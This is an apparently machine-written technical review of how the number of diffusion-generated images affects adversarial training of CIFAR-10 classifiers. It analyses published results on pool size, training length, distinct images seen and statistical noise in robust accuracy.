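# Diminishing returns from more generated images in adversarial training on CIFAR-10

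## Adversarial training with generated images, and what is being counted

Adversarial training makes image classifiers resist small, deliberately chosen changes to their input. It needs far more images than ordinary training, and since 2021 researchers have generated many of the extra images with diffusion models, which learn from existing pictures how to turn random noise into new ones. Most of the measurements come from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The first million generated images make a CIFAR-10 classifier much more resistant. Later millions add less, and the point at which the gains stop depends partly on how one counts the images.

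### Attack and training

An adversarial example is an image that looks almost the same as a normal photograph to a person but that a network misclassifies. The size of the change needs a limit, because otherwise an attacker could replace the image with a different one. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each value by at most 8. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after an attack within this limit, and clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the images are unaltered.

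The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for a change inside the permitted box S, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that change (the outer minimum). In practice, for each batch of images, the training program first computes a harmful change for every image, then updates the weights on the altered batch.

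No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the program approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a random point in the box, PGD repeats the step

$$x_{k} = \Pi\big(x_{k-1} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

For each colour value, the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises. The step moves every value by a fixed amount α in that direction, and the projection Π pulls any value that has left the box back inside. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) took ten steps of 2/255 during training. The box is 16/255 wide, so ten steps are enough to cross it.

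Each of those ten steps requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, so together they take a lot of computation. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) say in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that adversarial training typically runs more than ten times slower than ordinary training. Processing images therefore takes most of the computation, which is one reason to distinguish the number of images in a set from the number of times training uses them.

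Zhang and colleagues also introduced TRADES, the loss function behind most of the experiments with generated images. In the notation now common it reads

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \cdot \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term, the cross-entropy CE, penalises wrong answers on the unaltered image. The second compares the network's class probabilities for the original image with those for an attacked version x′, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. The factor β, which the original paper writes as 1/λ, sets the weight of the second term.

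Raising β usually increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 5 on a small network, robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 44.7 to 50.6 percent, while clean accuracy fell from 87.0 to 81.7 percent. With a million generated images, however, Wang and colleagues found that robust accuracy peaked at β = 5 and fell very slightly above it, so they trained with 5. The second term does not use the label y, which is helpful for images whose labels may be wrong.

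### Measuring the result

Robust accuracy is measured by attacking the network, and a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some failures of plain PGD to its fixed step size and others to the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss shrinks to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow even where adversarial examples exist.

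Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm on a loss that stays unchanged when someone rescales the network's outputs, aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the network, up to 5,000 times per image.

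An image counts as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under all four AutoAttack attacks. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 published models and, in all but a case or two, got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten points. AutoAttack has since become the standard test, and from here on "robust accuracy" without further qualification means accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. PGD-40, a plain PGD attack with 40 steps, takes less compute and is used for routine checks during training. Accuracy under PGD-40 tends to be about a point higher. In one standard setting, Wang and colleagues measured 64.61 percent with PGD-40 and 63.35 percent with AutoAttack.

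Nearly all the networks discussed here are WideResNets, a standard convolutional design. The name WRN-28-10 means 28 layers and a width multiplier of 10. That network has 36 million parameters, and WRN-70-16 has 267 million. The usual measure of generated images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the set of generated images with the set of real ones, using features extracted by an image-recognition network. A lower FID means the two sets are closer, but it does not measure the quality of any single image. The two most important diffusion models here are DDPM (2020) and EDM (2022), which reach FIDs of 3.17 and 1.97 on CIFAR-10 without using class labels.

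### Why 50,000 images are too few

Long training rarely harms ordinary networks, but *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed on several datasets that it harms adversarially trained ones. On CIFAR-10, the network's robust accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack reached 56.8 percent shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6 percent by the end of training, although robustness on the training images kept improving. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting. The simplest fix they found was to stop early and keep the best intermediate version of the network.

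A widely held explanation is that the training set is too small. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved a version of this for a toy problem in which each of two classes is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. They set the overlap of the clouds so that a single example suffices for 99 percent ordinary accuracy. Robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation size requires a number of examples that grows roughly as √d, whatever the learning algorithm. The theorem does not model photographs, so it gives no figure for CIFAR-10. But the same paper reports that a wide residual network fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly under attack, yet reached only 47 percent accuracy on attacked test images, against about 87 percent on clean ones. Such a large gap between training and test accuracy under attack is what one would expect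 if robust learning needed more data.

The first large set of extra images consisted of real pictures. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the much larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. They labeled these with an ordinary classifier and trained on all the images with TRADES. Under their strongest PGD attack (AutoAttack did not yet exist), robust accuracy rose from 55.4 percent for the earlier TRADES model to 62.5 percent. The machine-made labels were good enough that replacing them with true labels, on a dataset of house numbers, added less than half a percentage point.

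Diminishing returns were already visible in this work, where 100,000 extra images gave roughly half the gain of 500,000. Carmon and colleagues warned, though, that difficulty tuning the training settings made the trend hard to interpret. The supply of suitable real images was also limited, and the curators of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew the collection because it contained offensive images.

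### The pipeline

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced the images from outside CIFAR-10 with generated ones, and their method has changed little since. They first train a generator and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Before training the robust network, they sample a large pool of images from the generator once, label each image with the classifier, and store the pool on disk. They then train the robust network on batches that mix original and generated images in a fixed proportion. Since no stage uses outside images, anything the pool contributes must come from the same 50,000 images. Their largest pool held 100 million DDPM images.

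Wang and colleagues kept this arrangement but swapped the generator for EDM. They used a version that generates images of a requested class, so the classifier was no longer needed to label them. For a pool of one million, they generated five million images, scored them all with the classifier and kept the best-scoring fifth of each class. For larger pools, they kept every image. Comparing their results for one million and five million images therefore also compares selected with unselected images, which is easy to miss in the tables.

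The papers report the proportion of original images in each batch, which they call the "original-to-generated ratio". Their ratio of 0.3 means that three images in ten are original, so the generated share, the fraction of each batch that comes from the pool, is 0.7.

The pipeline is still in use. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 results for training sets with zero to 50 million generated images.

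### Pool size, draws and distinct images

When a paper reports training on 50 million generated images, that figure is the pool size, the number of different images available on disk. The pool size differs from the number of draws, which is how many times training takes an image from the pool, counting repeats. It also differs from the number of distinct images seen, which counts each image used in training once.

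Pool size does not determine the length of training in these experiments. An epoch would normally be one pass through the whole training set, but here it is always 50,000 images, the size of the original CIFAR-10 training set, whatever the size of the pool. With a generated share of 0.7, each epoch consists of 15,000 original images and 35,000 from the pool. It follows that

draws = epochs × 50,000 × generated share

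and pool size appears nowhere in the formula. Batch size is missing too, since it only settles how many weight updates the same draws are divided into.

Take a run of 100 epochs at a generated share of 0.7, which makes 3.5 million draws. With a pool of one million, training uses each generated image three or four times on average. Enlarge the pool to ten million and the run takes exactly as long, but at least 6.5 million of the images never leave the disk. A pool of 100 million could not raise the number of distinct images seen above 3.5 million either. (The exact number depends on chance repeats, and one can calculate it from the pool size and the draws.)

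So if robust accuracy stays flat as the pool grows, the network may have nothing more to gain from new images. Or the run may have been too short to train on many of the added images, in which case the larger pool did little except replace some repeats with new images. Telling these apart requires experiments that vary the number of epochs as well as the pool size.

The two also require different kinds of computation. Wang and colleagues report that training a WRN-28-10 on four A100 GPUs takes 3.45 minutes per epoch, or about 23 hours for 400 epochs, whatever the size of the pool. Generating five million images took them about 11 hours on the same number of A100s. At that rate, a pool of 50 million would take about 110 hours, but they would only have to generate it once.

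### How large a difference has to be

Many of the gains at large pool sizes are a few tenths of a point, which is comparable to the sampling error in measured accuracy. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so if a network's true robust accuracy is 64 percent, the standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 10,000), or about 0.5 points. A different set of 10,000 similar photographs could easily have given 63.5 or 64.5 percent.

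This overstates the uncertainty when two networks are tested on the same images, as they are in all these comparisons. An unusually hard test set lowers both scores, and only the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If there are 600 such images among the 10,000, the standard error of the difference is about √600 images, or 0.25 points, compared with 0.7 for two separate test sets. Calculating it for a real pair requires the result for each image, which a table of percentages doesn't give.

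Training adds a second kind of noise, because the same recipe run with different random numbers produces a slightly different network. Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 five times with one million generated images and got 63.35 ± 0.12 percent. Gowal and colleagues trained ten such networks without generated images and got 54.44 ± 0.39 percent, a spread about three times as wide. If ±0.12 is typical of runs with generated data, two single runs of the same recipe will often differ by 0.2 points, and a gap of about 0.3 is weak evidence that one pool is better than another. That estimate rests on only five runs in one setting, but most settings in this literature have a single run. Saturation therefore means the range of pool sizes where adding more images changes robust accuracy by no more than repeated runs differ. A real gain of 0.1 points could go undetected in that range.

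## From one million to one hundred million DDPM images

In 2021, Gowal and colleagues trained most of their networks with one million DDPM images. For their best results, they used 100 million and trained for longer. The table shows robust accuracy in percent for WRN-28-10, WRN-70-16 and ResNet-18, a much smaller residual network with 11 million parameters.

| Network | No generated images | 1 million, 400 epochs | 100 million, 2,000 epochs |
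|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.64 | – | 58.50 |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44 | 60.73 | 63.38 |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.14 | 63.58 | 66.10 |

(They added one more targeted attack to AutoAttack, which lowered these figures by 0.13 points at most.)

The first million images raised robust accuracy by 6.3 points on WRN-28-10 and 6.4 on WRN-70-16. The next 99 million added 2.65 and 2.5 points, and raised clean accuracy from 86.0 to 87.5 percent on WRN-28-10 and from 86.9 to 88.7 percent on WRN-70-16. WRN-70-16's final robust accuracy of 66.10 percent beat every entry then listed on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks. The best entry trained with outside photographs had reached 65.87 percent.

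The first million images helped so much partly because they stopped robust overfitting. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same team, found that with a million DDPM images, robust accuracy on test images no longer fell after the learning rate was cut. Weight averaging, which uses a running average of the network's recent versions as the final network, also became more useful because those versions were no longer getting worse. Once overfitting has stopped, further images have to help in some other way, so it is not surprising that they help less.

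### Five times the training

The 2.5-point gain from the next 99 million images can't be attributed to pool size alone, because training also increased from 400 to 2,000 epochs. With the one-million pool, Rebuffi and colleagues used generated images for 70% of training examples. At that share, 400 epochs make 14 million draws, or about 14 per image. If the longer run kept the same share, it made 70 million draws from the pool of 100 million, so at least 30 million images were never used. If it also drew at random with repeats, it used only about 50 million distinct images.

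Even the factor of five is uncertain, because Rebuffi and colleagues list the same two results for one million images, 60.73 and 63.58 percent, but give the training length as 800 epochs rather than 400. The later paper's 400 epochs fit its count of 19,000 weight updates at 1,024 images each. If 800 is correct, the longer run was two and a half times as long as the shorter one.

Separating the effect of pool size from that of longer training would take one more run, with either one million images for 2,000 epochs or 100 million for 400. Gowal and colleagues report neither. Pool size may be responsible for less than 2.5 points, but it could also be responsible for more. In 2,000 epochs, a network would use each image in a one-million pool 70 times. If that brought back some overfitting, the larger pool would be preventing a loss as well as adding a gain.

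The same paper has some evidence that the benefit of generated images depends on training length, though it comes from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million larger photographs, with an attack limit of 4/255. Five million DDPM images raised a large residual network's robust accuracy by 2.3 points when it trained for 100 epochs, but by only 0.9 points when it trained for 200.

### Training on generated images alone

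In an appendix, Gowal and colleagues used a simpler setting, training WRN-28-10 on different numbers of generated images and none of the original photographs. They tested each network on the real CIFAR-10 test set and on 10,000 new images from the same generator. They did this with DDPM and with BigGAN, an older generator of a different type.

More images generally helped with both generators. But the networks trained on DDPM images reached 58.43 percent on real test images, four points better than the same network gets from the 50,000 real photographs. Those trained on BigGAN images reached only 43.34 percent, which is 11 points worse than with the real photographs.

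The second test helps explain the difference. With a million images, the DDPM-trained network did 5.74 points better on new DDPM images than on real ones. For BigGAN the gap was 51.61 points, which puts robust accuracy on new BigGAN images at about 95 percent. Since that network had never seen these test images, it must have learned to classify BigGAN images robustly rather than simply memorising its training set, but much of what it learned did not apply to real images. A larger pool teaches a network more about what the generator produces, and at 95 percent there was little left to learn about BigGAN.

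The 51.61-point BigGAN gap combines the generator's own faults with the effect of selecting its images. Gowal and colleagues generated five million BigGAN images and kept the million that an ordinary classifier scored highest, but did not filter the DDPM images this way. Images that score highly are probably also easier to classify under attack, and they vary less. Some of the gap may also arise because BigGAN images are easy to classify, which would raise accuracy on them without making the network worse on real images.

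### When a generator could replace the real distribution

Gowal and colleagues also asked under what conditions training on generated images would be as good as training on unlimited real ones. Write D for the distribution of real images and G for the distribution the generator samples from. With an endless supply of generated images, the best that training can find is

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} \mathbf{1}\{f_\theta(x+\delta)\neq c(x)\}\Big]$$

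Here c is the ordinary classifier that labels the generated images, and the bracket equals 1 if some permitted change δ makes the network's prediction differ from that label, and 0 otherwise. The ideal weights θ* minimise the same expression with D in place of G and the true label in place of c(x).

For a network of limited capacity, one that cannot fit every possible image, two conditions together guarantee that θ̂ performs as well as θ*:

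- the labelling classifier is right on every realistic image;
- G and D assign the same probability to every set of realistic images.

The proof takes one line, because under these conditions the two minimisation problems are identical.

The second condition is very demanding, and it doesn't explain an odd result from the same paper. Gowal and colleagues fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the 5,000 training images of each class and sampled a million images from the ten Gaussians. The samples are coloured blurs. Yet when they made up a fifth of each batch, the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 rose by 0.93 points. (Once they made up more than half, it fell below the level without them.)

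So the paper gives another set of conditions, for a network of infinite capacity. The labelling classifier must again be right on realistic images, but G no longer has to match D. G only needs some chance of producing images in every region where real ones occur, and it must never produce an image that lies within attack range of a realistic image but gets a different label. A network of infinite capacity can then reach zero error under attack on generated images. Since those images cover every region where real images occur, the error on real images must be zero too. It doesn't matter how often each kind of image appears, because the network never has to trade accuracy on one kind for accuracy on another.

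A network of limited capacity does have to make such trade-offs, and how it makes them depends on the proportions of images in G. If the generator produces too many easy frontal views of cars and too few odd angles, the network devotes too much of its capacity to the frontal views, and another hundred million images in the same proportions won't correct that. The argument for a ceiling is that as the pool grows, the network approaches the best solution for G, and its remaining shortfall on real images depends on how far G is from D. Gowal and colleagues support this argument with an earlier theorem that bounds the error under attack by a distance between the two distributions, and they expect better generators to give more robust networks.

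Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so breaking them does not prove that a ceiling exists. Real training routinely breaks them. The classifier that labelled the DDPM images has 95.68 percent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. When Gowal and colleagues replaced it with one that had only 74.47 percent accuracy, WRN-28-10 still reached 58.15 percent robust accuracy, 2.6 points less than with the original classifier's labels.

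Pool size can also matter because the supply of generated images is finite, unlike in the idealised conditions. Suppose some kind of picture makes up one in ten thousand real photographs but only one in a million generated ones. A pool of one million then contains about one example, and a pool of 100 million about a hundred. The larger pool underrepresents that kind of picture just as much, but a large network might learn something from a hundred examples that it could not learn from one. In an experiment with artificial mixtures of images, Gowal and colleagues did find that larger networks gain more when a poor generator covers more of the real distribution.

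### What carries over from a proxy distribution

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Using Proxy Distributions*, worked on the same problem at about the same time and made the role of distance explicit. Their "proxy distribution" is G, the generator's approximation to the real one. Instead of robust accuracy at a fixed limit, they measure average robustness, the mean distance from an image to the nearest image that the network h gets wrong:

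$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{h(x')\neq y} d(x,x')\Big]$$

Let T be a training set of n images sampled from G. Average robustness on real images then splits exactly into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)=\mathrm{Rob}(h,T)+\big[\mathrm{Rob}(h,G)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,T)\big]+\big[\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,G)\big]$$

The first part is robustness on the training images. The first bracket is the change in robustness from those images to new ones by the same generator, and Sehwag and colleagues call its size the generalization penalty. The last bracket is the change in robustness from generated images to real ones, and its size is the distribution-shift penalty.

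The generalization penalty shrinks towards zero as the number of images grows, because a larger sample from G resembles G more closely, so a network does about as well on new generated images as on those it trained on. Robustness on the training images may also fall as n grows, since a million images are harder to fit than 50,000. The number of images affects the distribution-shift penalty only through the network that training produces.

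Sehwag and colleagues proved that for every classifier, as long as D and G contain the classes in equal proportions,

$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,G)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big|\le \mathrm{CWD}(D,G)$$

The conditional Wasserstein distance (CWD) compares real and generated images within each class. It is the smallest average distance between paired images that any pairing of the two sets can achieve, averaged over the classes.

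The proof uses the triangle inequality. Suppose a real image of a cat is paired with a generated one, and a small change to the generated image makes the network misclassify it. Moving from the real image to the generated one and then making that change leads to the same misclassified image. The real image's distance to an error is therefore at most the generated image's distance to an error plus the distance between the two images. Averaging over all pairs gives one half of the inequality being proved, and swapping the roles of real and generated images gives the other.

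The bound shrinks to (1 − p) times CWD when a fraction p of the training distribution is real and the rest is generated, so a generated share of 0.7 would reduce it by 30 percent. However, the theorem assumes a mixture with the real distribution, while actual training has only 50,000 real images and would use each of them 600 times in 2,000 epochs at that share. Mixing in these images lowers the distribution-shift penalty in theory, but repeating them leaves a generalization penalty that adding generated images cannot remove.

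This theorem mainly limits how much robustness a network can lose between generated and real images, rather than setting a ceiling on robust accuracy. The network may lose less than the limit. Sehwag and colleagues showed that for any classifier, and any loss up to its full average robustness, some distribution G makes the loss exactly equal to the distance. They left open whether a training method could do much better than the bound on average.

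The bound also can't be turned into a percentage for CIFAR-10. No one knows D, so no one can compute the distance exactly, and average robustness doesn't convert into accuracy at 8/255. If the distance in pixel values were larger than 8/255, which seems quite possible for photographs, the bound would allow a loss greater than the attack limit. Sehwag and colleagues instead checked the bound on an artificial problem with ten classes of 128-dimensional Gaussian data, where the difference in robustness stayed below the calculated bound.

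### Was distance the limit in 2021?

Sehwag and colleagues also varied the number of images, from 2,000 to 10 million. They trained ResNet-18, a small network, only on images from StyleGAN, which generates them much faster than DDPM. Robust accuracy kept improving over the whole range, both on new StyleGAN images and on the CIFAR-10 test set. They say that the computation needed for training grows almost in proportion to the number of images, so they trained and tested with only four PGD steps, a weak attack. That growth suggests the larger sets also got longer training, as in the work of Gowal and colleagues.

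In their best result from training on real and generated images together, a WRN-34-10 reached 60.3 percent robust accuracy under AutoAttack with ten million DDPM images. Gowal and colleagues got 60.73 percent from the slightly smaller WRN-28-10 with one million. The training recipes differ in several ways, so the comparison is little help in measuring the benefit of ten million images, but it does show that a tenfold larger pool can matter less than the rest of the recipe.

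There is good evidence that distance matters when the number of images is fixed. Sehwag and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-18 on one million images from each of seven generators, again without real images, and robust accuracy on the real test set ranged from 32.4 to 53.1 percent.

It is less clear whether the distance between D and G limited the final robust accuracy of the 100-million-image runs. Gowal and colleagues trained all three networks on DDPM images, so the distance was the same each time, but robust accuracy ranged from 58.50 percent on ResNet-18 to 66.10 percent on WRN-70-16. The images alone therefore did not set the limit for the two smaller networks. One can't tell whether they did for WRN-70-16, because there was no larger network or larger pool of images to compare it with.

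The comparison with real photographs favours the distance explanation more. Rebuffi and colleagues trained the same two WideResNets with the 500,000 real images from outside CIFAR-10 that Carmon and colleagues had collected, and got 63.05 and 65.88 percent. Doing very slightly better with DDPM images took 100 million of them and longer training. If only the number of images mattered, half a million should not have come so close. In 2023, Wang and colleagues matched the 63.38 percent that WRN-28-10 reached with 100 million DDPM images, using one million selected images from EDM, a better diffusion model.

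## The 2023 test of pool sizes from 50,000 to 50 million

The 2021 experiments with 100 million images changed pool size and training length together. Wang and colleagues kept training length fixed and varied the pool size, training ten WRN-28-10 networks for 400 epochs each, at a batch size of 512, with between zero and 50 million EDM images. Gowal and colleagues had run a similar series with DDPM images, but it stopped at one million and left out the original photographs.

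Wang and colleagues set aside 1,024 of the CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them with PGD-40 during every epoch, and kept the version of the network that did best on them. In the table, "best" is that version's robust accuracy on the test set, and "last" is the robust accuracy of the network at the end of training. Clean accuracy is the highest reached at any epoch. All accuracies are in percent.

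| Generated images | Best epoch | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 84.55 | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 86.15 | 55.71 | 48.85 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 88.20 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 89.71 | 59.91 | 59.11 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 90.76 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 394 | 91.13 | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 5 million | 395 | 91.15 | 64.05 | 64.05 |
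| 10 million | 396 | 91.25 | 64.19 | 64.28 |
| 20 million | 399 | 91.17 | 64.27 | 64.16 |
| 50 million | 395 | 91.24 | 64.53 | 64.51 |

The 54.37 percent in the top row is a useful check on the experiment because it almost matches the 54.44 percent that Gowal and colleagues, using different software and hardware, averaged over ten networks trained without generated images.

Going from 50,000 to 500,000 generated images raises the best robust accuracy by 7.05 points. Increasing the pool to five million adds another 1.29 points, and adding 45 million more images, for a total of 50 million, adds 0.48. Each step adds ten times as many images as the one before, so the gain per image falls much faster than the gain per step.

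The AutoAttack accuracy for 200,000 images looks a little low. The highest PGD-40 accuracy in that run was 61.69 percent, 1.8 points above the AutoAttack figure, while the gap in the other rows is between 0.8 and 1.3 points. Because AutoAttack is slow, Wang and colleagues ran it only on the version of the model they had kept and on the last one, and the kept version may not have been the run's most robust. The early gains are more even under PGD-40: 2.9 points from 50,000 to 100,000 images, 1.8 to 200,000, 2.2 to 500,000 and 0.8 to one million.

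Clean accuracy levels off sooner. It reaches 91.13 percent with one million images and stays between 91.15 and 91.25 percent for all the larger pools. That gain of at most 0.12 points is within the ±0.15 variation across five repeated runs with one million images. Any benefit from generating more than a million images was therefore limited to accuracy on attacked images.

### Are the late gains larger than the noise?

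Robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.12 points across those five repeated runs. If runs with other pools vary by the same amount, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.12 × √2, or 0.17 points.

Doubling the pool from five to ten million adds 0.14 points, and doubling it again adds 0.08. Both gains are smaller than the standard deviation of 0.17 points, so either could easily be chance. Going from 20 to 50 million adds 0.26 points, or one and a half standard deviations, which is still weak evidence. The order of neighbouring pools means little, since the ten-million run beats the 20-million run by 0.12 points in the last versions of the networks.

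The full increase of 0.48 points from 5 million to 50 million images is probably real. It is 2.8 times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs. If the standard deviation of a single run were exactly 0.12 points, a difference that large would occur by chance about once in 200 comparisons. But 0.12 is a rough estimate from five runs, and allowing for that makes it about once in 20. The two results in between also fit a slow, steady rise, since both are within 0.1 points of a straight line from 64.05 to 64.53 on a logarithmic scale of pool size.

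This conclusion applies only to the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set. Another set of photographs could shift the difference by perhaps a quarter of a point either way. With that uncertainty added, the 0.48-point difference is no longer strong evidence that the larger pool gives a more robust network in general. I estimate that saturation starts somewhere around 10 or 20 million images for this network and training length, but one run per pool is too few for a more precise estimate.

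### Overfitting ends before the peak stops rising

Without generated images, robust accuracy falls by 9.08 points between the best epoch and the end of training. The drop shrinks to 6.86 points with 50,000 generated images, 5.43 with 100,000 and 0.80 with 200,000. With 500,000 or more, robust overfitting no longer occurs, as the best and last versions differ by at most 0.15 points in either direction and the best epoch is always among the last few.

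The best robust accuracy rises another 1.77 points as the pool grows from 500,000 to 50 million images, about ten times the standard deviation of a difference between two runs. Wang and colleagues write that images beyond the first 500,000 bring no significant improvement, which is true of the overfitting but not of the best robust accuracy.

The difference between the network at its peak and at the end of training matters most for small pools. When the pool grows from 50,000 to 500,000 images, the final network improves by 13.9 points. About half of that gain comes from a higher peak, and the other half from the network no longer getting worse after its peak. Measuring only the final network therefore shows a much steeper rise up to 500,000 images, but nearly the same slow rise beyond that.

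Training can avoid overfitting even when it reuses images. At a generated share of 0.7, each run makes 14 million draws from its pool of generated images. It therefore uses each generated image an average of 280 times with a pool of 50,000, 70 times with 200,000, and 28 times with 500,000. With the pool of 500,000, robust accuracy does not decline by the end of training, although the run also uses each original photograph about 120 times.

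### How many images a run can use

The same 14 million draws limit what a large pool can contribute. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that Wang and colleagues sampled with replacement, so an image could be drawn again before others had been drawn at all.

Suppose the pool holds P images and training makes n draws. One draw misses a particular image with probability 1 − 1/P, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/P)ⁿ. For a large pool this is very nearly exp(−n/P). Each image therefore has a chance of 1 − exp(−n/P) of appearing at least once, and adding up over the pool gives

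$$\text{expected distinct images seen} = P\,\big(1 - e^{-n/P}\big)$$

For a pool of 50 million, n/P is 14/50, or 0.28, and exp(−0.28) is 0.756, so about 76 percent of the images never appear in training. The network trains on the other 12.2 million. The next table gives the same calculation for the other large pools.

| Pool size | Average draws per image | Distinct images seen | Share of pool used | Robust accuracy, best |
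|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 28 | 0.5 million | 100% | 62.76 |
| 1 million | 14 | 1.0 million | 100% | 63.35 |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 4.7 million | 94% | 64.05 |
| 10 million | 1.4 | 7.5 million | 75% | 64.19 |
| 20 million | 0.7 | 10.1 million | 50% | 64.27 |
| 50 million | 0.28 | 12.2 million | 24% | 64.53 |

(The paper gives two rules for the generated share, 0.7 as the default for these experiments and 0.8 for pools above one million. The five-million result matches, under both AutoAttack and PGD-40, a result that Wang and colleagues list elsewhere for 0.7. With 0.8 there would be 16 million draws, and the 50-million run would see 13.7 million distinct images.)

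Increasing the pool from five million to 50 million images thus multiplies the number of distinct images seen by only 2.6. The gain per tenfold increase in pool size drops from 1.29 points between 500,000 and five million to 0.48 points between five million and 50 million. Per tenfold increase in distinct images seen, the gains over the same two ranges are 1.33 and 1.16 points, a much smaller drop. The 1.16 figure has a standard error of about 0.4, so the data are consistent with a real slowdown but also with none.

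Returns still diminish on this measure, since the increase from 50,000 to 500,000 images added 7.05 points and training used every image in both pools. The further flattening after five million may largely be a product of the design. Even an endless pool could supply only 14 million distinct images in 400 epochs, 15 percent more than the 50-million pool did. At 1.16 points per tenfold increase, the extra images would add 0.07 points, so a larger pool could not have raised the curve much above 64.6 percent if the trend held.

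The calculation considers only new images and ignores how often training repeats old ones. Each image used in the five-million run appears about three times on average, compared with 1.15 times in the 50-million run. Bartoldson and colleagues found no notable difference between training without repeats and training in which interrupted jobs occasionally drew the same image again. Their repeats were infrequent, however, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of using every image three times.

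### Is the network too small?

Wang and colleagues instead attribute the levelling off to the WRN-28-10 having too little capacity to use all the generated images. They say this is why they used the much larger WRN-70-16 for their best results. They add that longer training can also help a network use a large pool.

As the pool grows, accuracy on the training images falls while accuracy on the test images improves. This could mean that the network is too small to fit all the data, but a network with capacity to spare would behave the same way if it saw most images only once or twice and had no chance to memorise them. Without generated images, robust accuracy at the end of training is nearly 60 points higher on training images than on test images. Memorisation probably accounts for most of that gap, so training accuracy should fall under either explanation.

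The explanations imply different results from longer training. If a WRN-28-10 had reached its capacity, further epochs with the same pool should add almost nothing. If it had not seen enough images, further epochs should help, and the advantage of 50 million images over five million should widen as the number of draws grows. Wang and colleagues did train longer with 20 million images, and robust accuracy rose well above the level it reaches after 400 epochs, so 64.5 percent was not the most this network could achieve. Testing whether the larger pool's advantage would also have grown requires several pool sizes at each training length.

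Another test would be to train a larger network, the WRN-70-16, for the same 400 epochs, once with five million images and once with 50 million. It would see the same 4.7 and 12.2 million distinct images as the smaller network did. If lack of capacity limits the WRN-28-10, the larger network should gain clearly more than 0.48 points from the larger pool. If the number of images seen is the main limit, the larger network should start from a higher level but gain about as much. Wang and colleagues do not report such a pair of runs. Their WRN-70-16 runs with more images are also longer.

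Both limits can operate at once, and a larger network may learn more from each image it sees. But later work by Bartoldson and colleagues weakens the case that capacity is the whole explanation. They trained networks just long enough to see each generated image about once, so pool size, draws and distinct images were nearly the same number. After more than 200 runs, they concluded that the WRN-70-16 behind the 2023 record was too large for the computation spent on it, and that a smaller network trained on more images would do better. Adding parameters is therefore not always the best response when more images seem to stop helping, although this result doesn't show that a WRN-28-10, with about a seventh of the parameters, had capacity to spare.

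### Doubts about the five-million result

Two of the three tenfold comparisons depend on the network trained with five million images, and there are reasons to be careful with it.

A classifier selected the images in the one-million pool but not those in the five-million pool, so the two pools differ in more than size. From one million to five million images, AutoAttack accuracy rises by 0.70 points but the highest PGD-40 accuracy rises by only 0.21. From five million to 50 million, they rise by 0.48 and 0.47 points. The gap between the two gains at the first step could be due to chance, or selection could affect the two measurements differently.

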